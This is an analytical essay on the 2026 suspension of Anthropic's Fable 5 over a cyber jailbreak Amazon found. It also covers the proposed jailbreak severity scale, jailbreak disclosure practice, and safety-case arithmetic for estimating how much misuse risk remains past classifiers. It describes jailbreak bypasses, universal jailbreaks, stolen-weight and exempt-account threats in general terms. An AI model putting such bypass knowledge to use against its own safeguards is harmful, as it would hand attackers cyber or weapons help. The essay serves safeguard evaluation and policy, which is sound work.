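Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and an early partner in Project Glasswing, was soon stress-testing Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way to get information that could be used in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

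Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The government did not publish the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited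 laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

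### The administration's case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration and was previously its "AI czar", gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and noted that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

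Other officials also blamed Anthropic. One told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, a privacy association. The administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat because none had passed the level set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the government first, so that the government could make sure its own defences were ready.

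This is a reasonable position for someone who has to decide within a day. A bypass matters more when the model is more dangerous, and nobody yet knew how much Amazon's method could unlock. Britain's AISI had found a partial jailbreak before the launch and was still trying to extend it when Fable 5 came out. If someone had used either method to gain full access to the model, a few weeks offline would have been a minor loss by comparison.

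But officials also needed evidence that the bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities. Mythos 5 had produced working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of trials. A bypass that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would have been alarming, unlike one that unlocked only routine bug-finding from the same model. Sacks assumed, when he referred to a cyberweapon, that Amazon had reached something like the exploit-writing ability, but neither the Mythos scores nor the existence of a bypass could establish that.

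The bypass may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

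Those worries would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cyber classifiers that Amazon bypassed. They would also mean that no test of Fable 5's safeguards could have fully resolved the government's concerns. The administration had another quarrel with Anthropic, over the Pentagon's use of its models, but Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order.

Critics also attacked how the government acted. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws for AI models that people use over the internet. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Anthropic agreed that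 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

### The same tasks on weaker models

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the night of the order, that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. It described the bypass method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, a demonstration of the method found a small number of minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

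*Redeploying Fable 5* gives a fuller comparison. Amazon had reported that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Zhu and colleagues' study of jailbreaks.

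If these results are right, Amazon found a real bypass, in that Fable 5 did work that its classifiers were supposed to stop. But the bypass gave attackers roughly zero uplift on these tasks, because they could have got the same work from several other models, including one made in China and so well outside the order's reach.

The comparison is much less informative about harder tasks, because a task that even the weakest model can complete is too easy to show what a stronger one could add. The results would have been the same even if Fable 5 were far better than the other models at exploiting difficult flaws. The important security question was whether someone could extend Amazon's method from an easy codebase to, say, an unknown flaw in a web browser.

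Anthropic could have tested this directly by applying Amazon's method to its Firefox test with the original classifiers in place. A success rate near the 8.8% that Opus 4.8 achieved would have suggested the method added little, while a rate near 88% would have meant it exposed nearly everything the classifiers were meant to protect. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports no such test. It also doesn't say how many attempts each model had, or whether the weaker models searched the whole codebase or were shown where to look, which would have made the task much easier.

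Anthropic also had a strong interest in the answer, because its best models were offline and it had filed to sell shares to the public. The most useful outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first reward programme for reporting security flaws. After Anthropic showed her Amazon's report, Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Her account supports Anthropic's description of the tasks, although Axios doesn't mention her repeating the tests on other models.

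Anthropic adds that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic built the safeguards and is reporting CAISI's opinion secondhand. That opinion is about the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't establish how far Amazon's particular method could go.

Anthropic classes all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as "minor", meaning that they got through only to the safety margin. The label fits the bug-finding better than the exploit. Anthropic counts writing exploits among the high-risk uses it means to block, so by its own categories the exploit seems to go beyond the margin. The comparison with weaker models suggests that a short demonstration of a simple, known flaw may still be harmless in practice.

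### The new classifier

Anthropic had said that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, but it still trained a classifier to block the technique. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too limited to help an attacker. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but this claim does not appear in Anthropic's own post.

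The figure covers only known attacks, as did the 99.7% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4's classifiers in 2025. It is good evidence that copying what Amazon did no longer works, but not that the classifier would stop a new variation.

Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. The size of the increase matters because so few coding requests are attacks. If programmers sent a million ordinary requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of them, it would interrupt 5,000 more legitimate requests every day, even if nobody was attempting Amazon's technique.

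Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request, a person who tried Amazon's method in July would have got much the same help from Opus 4.8 as from Fable 5 in June. The new classifier improved the result of a safeguard test without changing what an attacker could do on those tasks. It would reduce risk only if it also stopped people from extending the method to tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do.

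During the suspension, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no classifier could separate offensive from defensive ability this finely, so a company would have to stop blocking such requests or take away much of the model's ability to code. Anthropic says it aims to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and to block those they can't. A classifier reading a request to review code would therefore have to guess how hard the flaws are to find before anyone knows whether there are any. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the kind of work for which Fable 5 had been taken offline.

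### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its post on Fable 5's safeguards includes an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with levels CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

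Anthropic gives scoring rules for each of the four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is measured against the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to tell which parts to use.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
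- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** gets the full score if the technique is already public. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Scorers start with capability gain. If it is 0, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't fix it soon, but they may not lower it.

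Two invented cases show how much the first criterion matters. In the minor case, someone posts a prompt online that gets a protected model to find the flaws in a set of beginners' security exercises. The prompt works on a dozen kinds of flaw, usually on the first try. In the severe case, someone posts an equally reliable prompt that gets the model to write exploits for unknown flaws in browsers, phones and servers, which no other public model can do.

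| Criterion | Minor case | Severe case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free tools find the same flaws | 4, because even experts would work much faster | Capability: the quality of the output, compared with what attackers can already get |
| Breadth | Not scored | Full score | Both: which tasks the technique unblocks, and which of those the model can do well |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Full score | Both: how reliably the technique works, and how much of the attack the model completes |
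| Discoverability | Not scored | Full score | Safeguards: how hard the technique was to find, and who knows about it |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 | |

Someone who tested only the safeguards would see little difference between these cases. Both prompts are public, reliable and effective against a dozen or more kinds of request. Anthropic's own examples have the same pattern, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic rates a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a database attack taken from common tutorials as CJS-0.

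Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. But nobody could have worked that out from a demonstration of the bypass without the results from the other models, which officials apparently did not have in writing on June 12. Even with those results, the score would have applied only to what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, not to what they might have achieved with another week.

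### Criticisms of the scale

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four criteria a solid start but expects them to have the same problems as CVSS. A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine matters. Research cited in the newsletter found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than choosing them at random. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a system that gives more weight to context.

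The context of a jailbreak includes what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that has autonomous access to a company's live systems. The same technique could be a nuisance in the chatbot and a disaster in the agent, yet none of the four criteria covers what the model can access.

Another weakness comes from measuring capability gain against whatever else is available. This is the right way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but the baseline rises with every new model. If several companies' models can be jailbroken to give the same dangerous help, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak near zero. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with judging each open-weight release only by the risk it adds.

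Resilient Cyber also objects to companies owning the scale by which others will judge them. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses having helped to found that project, but companies that own the scale still have a conflict of interest. On June 12, Anthropic was arguing that a jailbreak was minor, and it was also the company with the most to lose if that was wrong.

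### Who hears about a jailbreak

Amazon could reach Anthropic's staff and the Treasury Secretary within days, but most people who find a jailbreak have nowhere good to report it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several of the companies the paper criticises. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

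In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

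Existing bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it isn't clear whether the finder may warn that company. Developers grade the submissions themselves, using criteria participants can't see, and have an incentive to grade them low because a universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

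The CJS scale could understate the risk of a technique that is kept confidential. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a nondisclosure agreement can help lower its severity rating. This makes sense if the reporter was the only person likely to find the technique, but it is misleading if the technique was easy to find, because someone else may soon discover it without being bound by an agreement.

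Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because of the pressure that followed the export order, since biological and chemical jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous, still go through the closed programme. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a release.

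Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other companies to adopt it and extend it beyond cybersecurity. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports, grade them with outside experts, warn every affected company and let the finder publish after allowing reasonable time for a fix. Software security has had an organisation of this kind since 1988. A clearinghouse with access to the models and the expertise to compare them quickly could have given the government and Anthropic an impartial grade, though not in the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it was given on June 12.

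### The November 2026 release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was voluntarily holding back models. Its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause had delayed some launches. CNN also reported the pause that day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

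Some coverage confused the release pause with a different decision in the same essay. Anthropic had also delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to make the model's parameters harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted that delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Better classifiers would not stop a thief who had the parameters, so ending the training delay would not by itself justify ending the release pause.

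Anthropic paused general releases because its safeguards fell short of a standard that rises with capability. Classifiers that were adequate for Fable 5.2, released the same month, could be inadequate for a stronger successor even if they were no easier to jailbreak, because each jailbreak would expose more capability. In his passage on the pause, Amodei doesn't state the standard or how far short of it the classifiers fell. When Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether it improved the classifiers or lowered the standard.

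## Combining the two results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries use safety cases. If Anthropic wrote one before resuming general releases, it would have to state the standard its classifiers must meet and explain how its capability and safeguard tests together show that the classifiers meet it.

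*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) explains how to build a safety case. The case starts with a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. It also records "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, if hacking exercises don't resemble real work, a low score on them doesn't support the claim that a model can't find serious software flaws.

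For misuse, a developer can argue either that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards, or that the safeguards prevent it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes both kinds of case. The first, called an inability case, rests on capability tests. Goemans and colleagues chose the inability case for their template because it is the simplest and best understood, and noted that developers mostly relied on it in 2024. Anthropic could no longer rely on an inability case for Claude Opus 4, nor could OpenAI for ChatGPT agent.

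The second kind of case needs both tests, because how strong the safeguards must be depends on how much harm the model could do without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) reports that some developers and outside researchers had begun to look for ways to turn safeguard results into estimates of remaining risk.

### The 2025 example safety case

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already published five principles for evaluating safeguards. A developer following them starts by stating what the safeguards must prevent and ends by judging whether the evidence is enough. The developer describes the safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help, those that keep attackers off the system, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. AISI also wants outsiders to produce or assess the evidence and to criticise the developer's reasoning.

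A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how much risk remained. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), which AISI staff co-wrote, addresses that gap. It describes a hypothetical developer whose capability tests have shown that its unrestricted model could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the model with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a certain number of deaths a year.

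The developer first measures how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of an attack, and red-teamers try to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

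Some safeguards would distort these curves. Banning red-teamers, for example, would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore lets them continue but adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the team can't try.

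Patching needs a different correction. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get every request fulfilled in one sitting, but a real attacker might need only a few answers a day and lose the jailbreak when the developer patches it the next day. The developer therefore updates its safeguards every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

The developer also has to consider attackers who buy a jailbreak instead of finding one. In the example, the developer rewards people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

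### From delay to harm

Clymer and colleagues then convert the delay into expected harm:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Experts estimate most of these quantities, using capability tests to work out *p*(*t*) for the unrestricted model. The developer then calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk with no model to get the harm that the model adds.

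The safeguard results come in through *p*(*t*). The example assumes that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unrestricted model, but take longer:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unrestricted(*r*/*Q*)

*Q* is the number of requests an attacker would make per day with the unrestricted model, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. An attacker facing the safeguards therefore takes *E*(*r*) longer to reach the same chance of success.

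Suppose that 200 people a year attempt an attack that nobody could carry out without AI. With an unrestricted model, anyone who works for 20 weeks has a 3% chance of success. If half of them persist that long, the expected number of successes is three a year. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards adds 15 weeks, and only one person in ten would persist for 35 weeks. The expected number falls to 0.6 a year, although those who persist still have a 3% chance of success.

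The developer continues this testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still had a long project to complete.

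A month would be much too slow for attacks that take only a few days, probably including some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers.

### A worked calculation

A much simpler formula is enough to show how the two kinds of test fit together:

extra successes = *N* × *q* × *k* × *u*

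*N* is the number of attempts, *q* is the share of attackers who defeat the safeguards, and *k* is the share of the model's help that survives the bypass. *u* is the uplift, or how much the unrestricted model raises an attacker's chance of success. Capability tests provide evidence about *u*, and safeguard tests provide evidence about *q*. Testers can estimate *k* by comparing answers before and after a jailbreak, as the studies of the jailbreak tax did. Estimates of *N* have to come from people who study attackers.

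In an invented case, attackers make 100 attempts a year, and the unrestricted model would raise each attempt's chance of success by two percentage points. Only 10% of attackers defeat the safeguards, and those who do get half the help the unrestricted model would give. The expected number of extra successes is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years. Without safeguards, it would be 100 × 0.02 = 2 a year.

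If the company had instead run its uplift trial on the protected product, and participants had got past the safeguards as often as real attackers do, the average uplift would have been only 0.001, because most people would have got no help and the rest would have got half the full amount. That figure already includes the effect of the safeguards, so if the company also multiplied it by *q* and *k*, it would get 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.005, which is twenty times too low.

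The correct calculation depends on which version of the model the trial used:

| Version used in the uplift trial | Measured uplift | Multiply by | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 0.02 | *N*, *q* and *k* | 0.1 |
| Model with a jailbreak already applied | 0.01 | *N* and *q* | 0.1 |
| Protected product | 0.001 | *N* only | 0.1 |

This double counting is easy to do by accident when the uplift figure comes from one chapter of a safety report and the jailbreak figure from another. RAND's attack-planning teams and the people who took OpenAI's ChatGPT agent quizzes both used models that could refuse, so discounting their results again for refusals would be a mistake. (Neither organisation did this.)

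Evaluators can prevent the mistake by stating exactly what they tested. In its plan for a working group on biological evaluations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) treats safeguards as part of the system configuration and notes that changing the configuration can change measured performance. SecureBio asks developers for one version of the model without safety filters or safety training and another close to what the public will get.

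### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula multiplies averages, which works only if the people who defeat the safeguards are typical attackers. They are probably more skilled than average. If the ten who got through in the invented case had an uplift of 0.08 instead of 0.02, the result would be 0.4, four times as high, even if the average for all 100 stayed the same. The formula could also give too high a result, because someone with a lot of relevant expertise may gain little from the model.

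Attackers can also share jailbreaks. A *q* of 0.1 could mean that one attacker in ten finds a way through alone, or that there is a 10% chance of a public jailbreak that lets in all 100. Both give an average of 0.1 extra successes a year, but in the second case most years have none, and in about one year in ten the expected number is 1. A company worried about the second case would gain more from finding and fixing public jailbreaks quickly than from making them slightly harder to discover.

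Measuring the *k* in the formula on separate questions could also overstate the danger. If a project fails whenever one of its steps fails, losing half the correct answers could remove nearly all the uplift.

Finally, the formula counts only the successes that one company's model adds. An attacker who can't get past that model's safeguards may turn to another company's model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in testing, while testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore each truthfully report a low figure for their own model while attackers got help from another company's.

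### Anthropic's argument without the multiplication

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies this kind of argument to known biological and chemical weapons. It concludes that the company's models add a "very low but not negligible" risk of catastrophe. The argument uses evidence about *u*, *q* and *k* but doesn't combine them into a number.

As evidence of uplift, Anthropic cites a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. When it cited the trial, Anthropic had not repeated it with Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It compares models like Opus 4.6 using automated tests and saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger protections. This is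 a sensible way to decide which protections a model needs, but it leaves the uplift from the most capable model unmeasured.

For the safeguards, Anthropic reports paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and averaging more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public. Those it learned about privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, which would be a serious problem for a safety case that depended on fixing them within a month.

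Anthropic has less evidence about *k*. It says that, "based on limited testing", most of the jailbreaks appeared to make the model less capable, and it gives this as one reason to think an attacker with a private jailbreak would struggle. If later jailbreaks preserve more of the model's ability, that part of the argument gets weaker, even if those jailbreaks are no easier to find.

### Stolen weights

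Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to defeat the classifiers, identity checks or bans, and can train away the refusals. For that person, *q* and *k* are both about 1. AISI's principles don't cover protection against theft, and the example safety case addresses it in one line, stating that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

A small amount of theft can matter more than a large improvement in the classifiers. Suppose five of the 100 attackers in the invented case had a stolen copy. They would add 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successes, slightly more than the other 95 combined. If the company made its safeguards ten times harder to defeat, the total would fall only from about 0.20 to 0.11.

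Anthropic considers two versions of this threat in its February report. In one, the attacker steals the weights. In the other, someone else steals them and makes an unprotected model widely available. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely. It says its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, though this claim excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. It is less worried about the second version because the thief would have to distribute the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

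A stolen model could also be more dangerous than the version Anthropic tested. The company had removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities, and it concedes that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this with further training. The uplift figure for a stolen copy should therefore come from a test that includes further training, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Attackers may be able to avoid the classifiers by taking over the account of a user who is exempt from them. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had exemptions too. Anthropic vets these users and watches for leaked credentials, but an attacker who took over one of their accounts would also have a *q* close to 1.

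### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

The best public figures on the effort needed to defeat safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts got past the first model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. For the second model, they needed a new universal jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

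But AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. If that is typical, *k* is close to 1, and the invented case gives about 0.2 extra successes instead of 0.1.

The 40-fold increase also applies to only one pair of models and one kind of misuse. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so companies can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models do. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder.

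If attackers could break the safeguards as quickly as AISI's experts did, the delay would hardly change the result of the example safety case, because someone who plans to spend months on a weapon can spare seven hours. The delay matters only if ordinary attackers are much slower, as AISI expects. If a novice took 100 times as long as an expert, breaking the first model would take about 17 hours, and breaking the second would take 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The improvement would then stop many people. But the factor of 100 is a guess, because AISI didn't measure novices, and a novice who finds a working jailbreak online avoids the delay.

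Expert hours are an unstable measure of a safeguard's strength because new attack tools can reduce the hours needed to defeat it, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took seven hours to defeat by hand could take much less human effort with such a tool.

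### GovAI's proposed standard

Companies currently report safeguard tests so differently that outsiders can rarely compare the results or use them in a calculation. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to change this.

The most useful recommendation here is that companies report both how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards, which correspond roughly to *q* and *k*. Companies usually emphasize the first more, but two products that each take experts ten hours to jailbreak pose very different risks if one then gives nearly perfect answers and the other gives mostly wrong ones.

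GovAI also wants companies to test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for different kinds of biological risk, and to report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Without that last figure, a company could get an excellent result with a filter too strict for ordinary use, as Anthropic's first prototype was.

Companies would report on each major version of a product separately. A single *q* for a model like Claude Opus 4.6 would be misleading, because some users are exempt from the classifiers that apply to the public. GovAI supports giving vetted researchers this exemption as models become more useful to science, but with extra oversight if companies also relax the model's own restrictions.

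The other recommendations are about change over time. Companies should say how their safeguards will get stronger as a model's uplift rises, even when it stays within the same capability tier. The simple formula supports this, since doubling *u* doubles the risk unless *q* or *k* falls. Companies should also explain how they reassess their safeguards when new findings appear.

GovAI acknowledges that most current tests cover only the safeguards around the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all three into overall "safeguard levels". A single level would be convenient for regulators, but companies should publish the separate results too, because a system could reach the same level either because jailbreaks are hard to find or because the answers they produce are low-quality. Anyone estimating the effect of a new jailbreak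 would need to know which reason applied.

### Objections to calculating the risk

The most common complaint is that the inputs are guesses. The example safety case lists only expert judgement as evidence for the uplift model's assumptions and most of its inputs. If each of the four inputs in the simple formula could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 1.6. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because they thought it would suggest a precision that nobody could yet achieve.

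Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally better than no model. They are probably right if people use it mainly for comparisons. In the simple formula, safeguards with a *q* of 0.1 and a *k* of 0.5 remove 95% of the risk whatever *N* and *u* are, so a company can compare two classifiers without knowing how many attackers there are. To decide whether the remaining 5% is acceptable, the company has to estimate *N* and *u*. Choosing pessimistic values for everything is safer but may block harmless products, and Clymer and colleagues worry that it would amount to "crying wolf".

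The example safety case requires testers who are better at jailbreaking than novices, so that mistakes lead the developer to overestimate the risk. This is its answer to the objection that testers aren't like real attackers. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and avoids anyone who owns shares in the company. It also keeps the test requests secret from the team that builds the safeguards.

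These rules deal better with weak or unmotivated testers than with having too few testers. Fifty experts may all be better than the average attacker and still miss a jailbreak that one of a million users finds by luck. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing after release and lets its red-teamers search the internet and black markets for other people's jailbreaks. This helps only if the people who find jailbreaks publish, sell or report them. Anthropic watches for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than its bounty, since a hacker who could sell one for more elsewhere would have less reason to report it.

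Safeguards also change after testing. Anthropic has repeatedly altered its classifiers, sometimes to strengthen them and sometimes to make them cheaper, and says it generally runs a new bounty before deploying a significant change. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The updates may well have worked, but AISI's six-hour result applies to the old safeguards, so a safety case for the new ones would need a new test.
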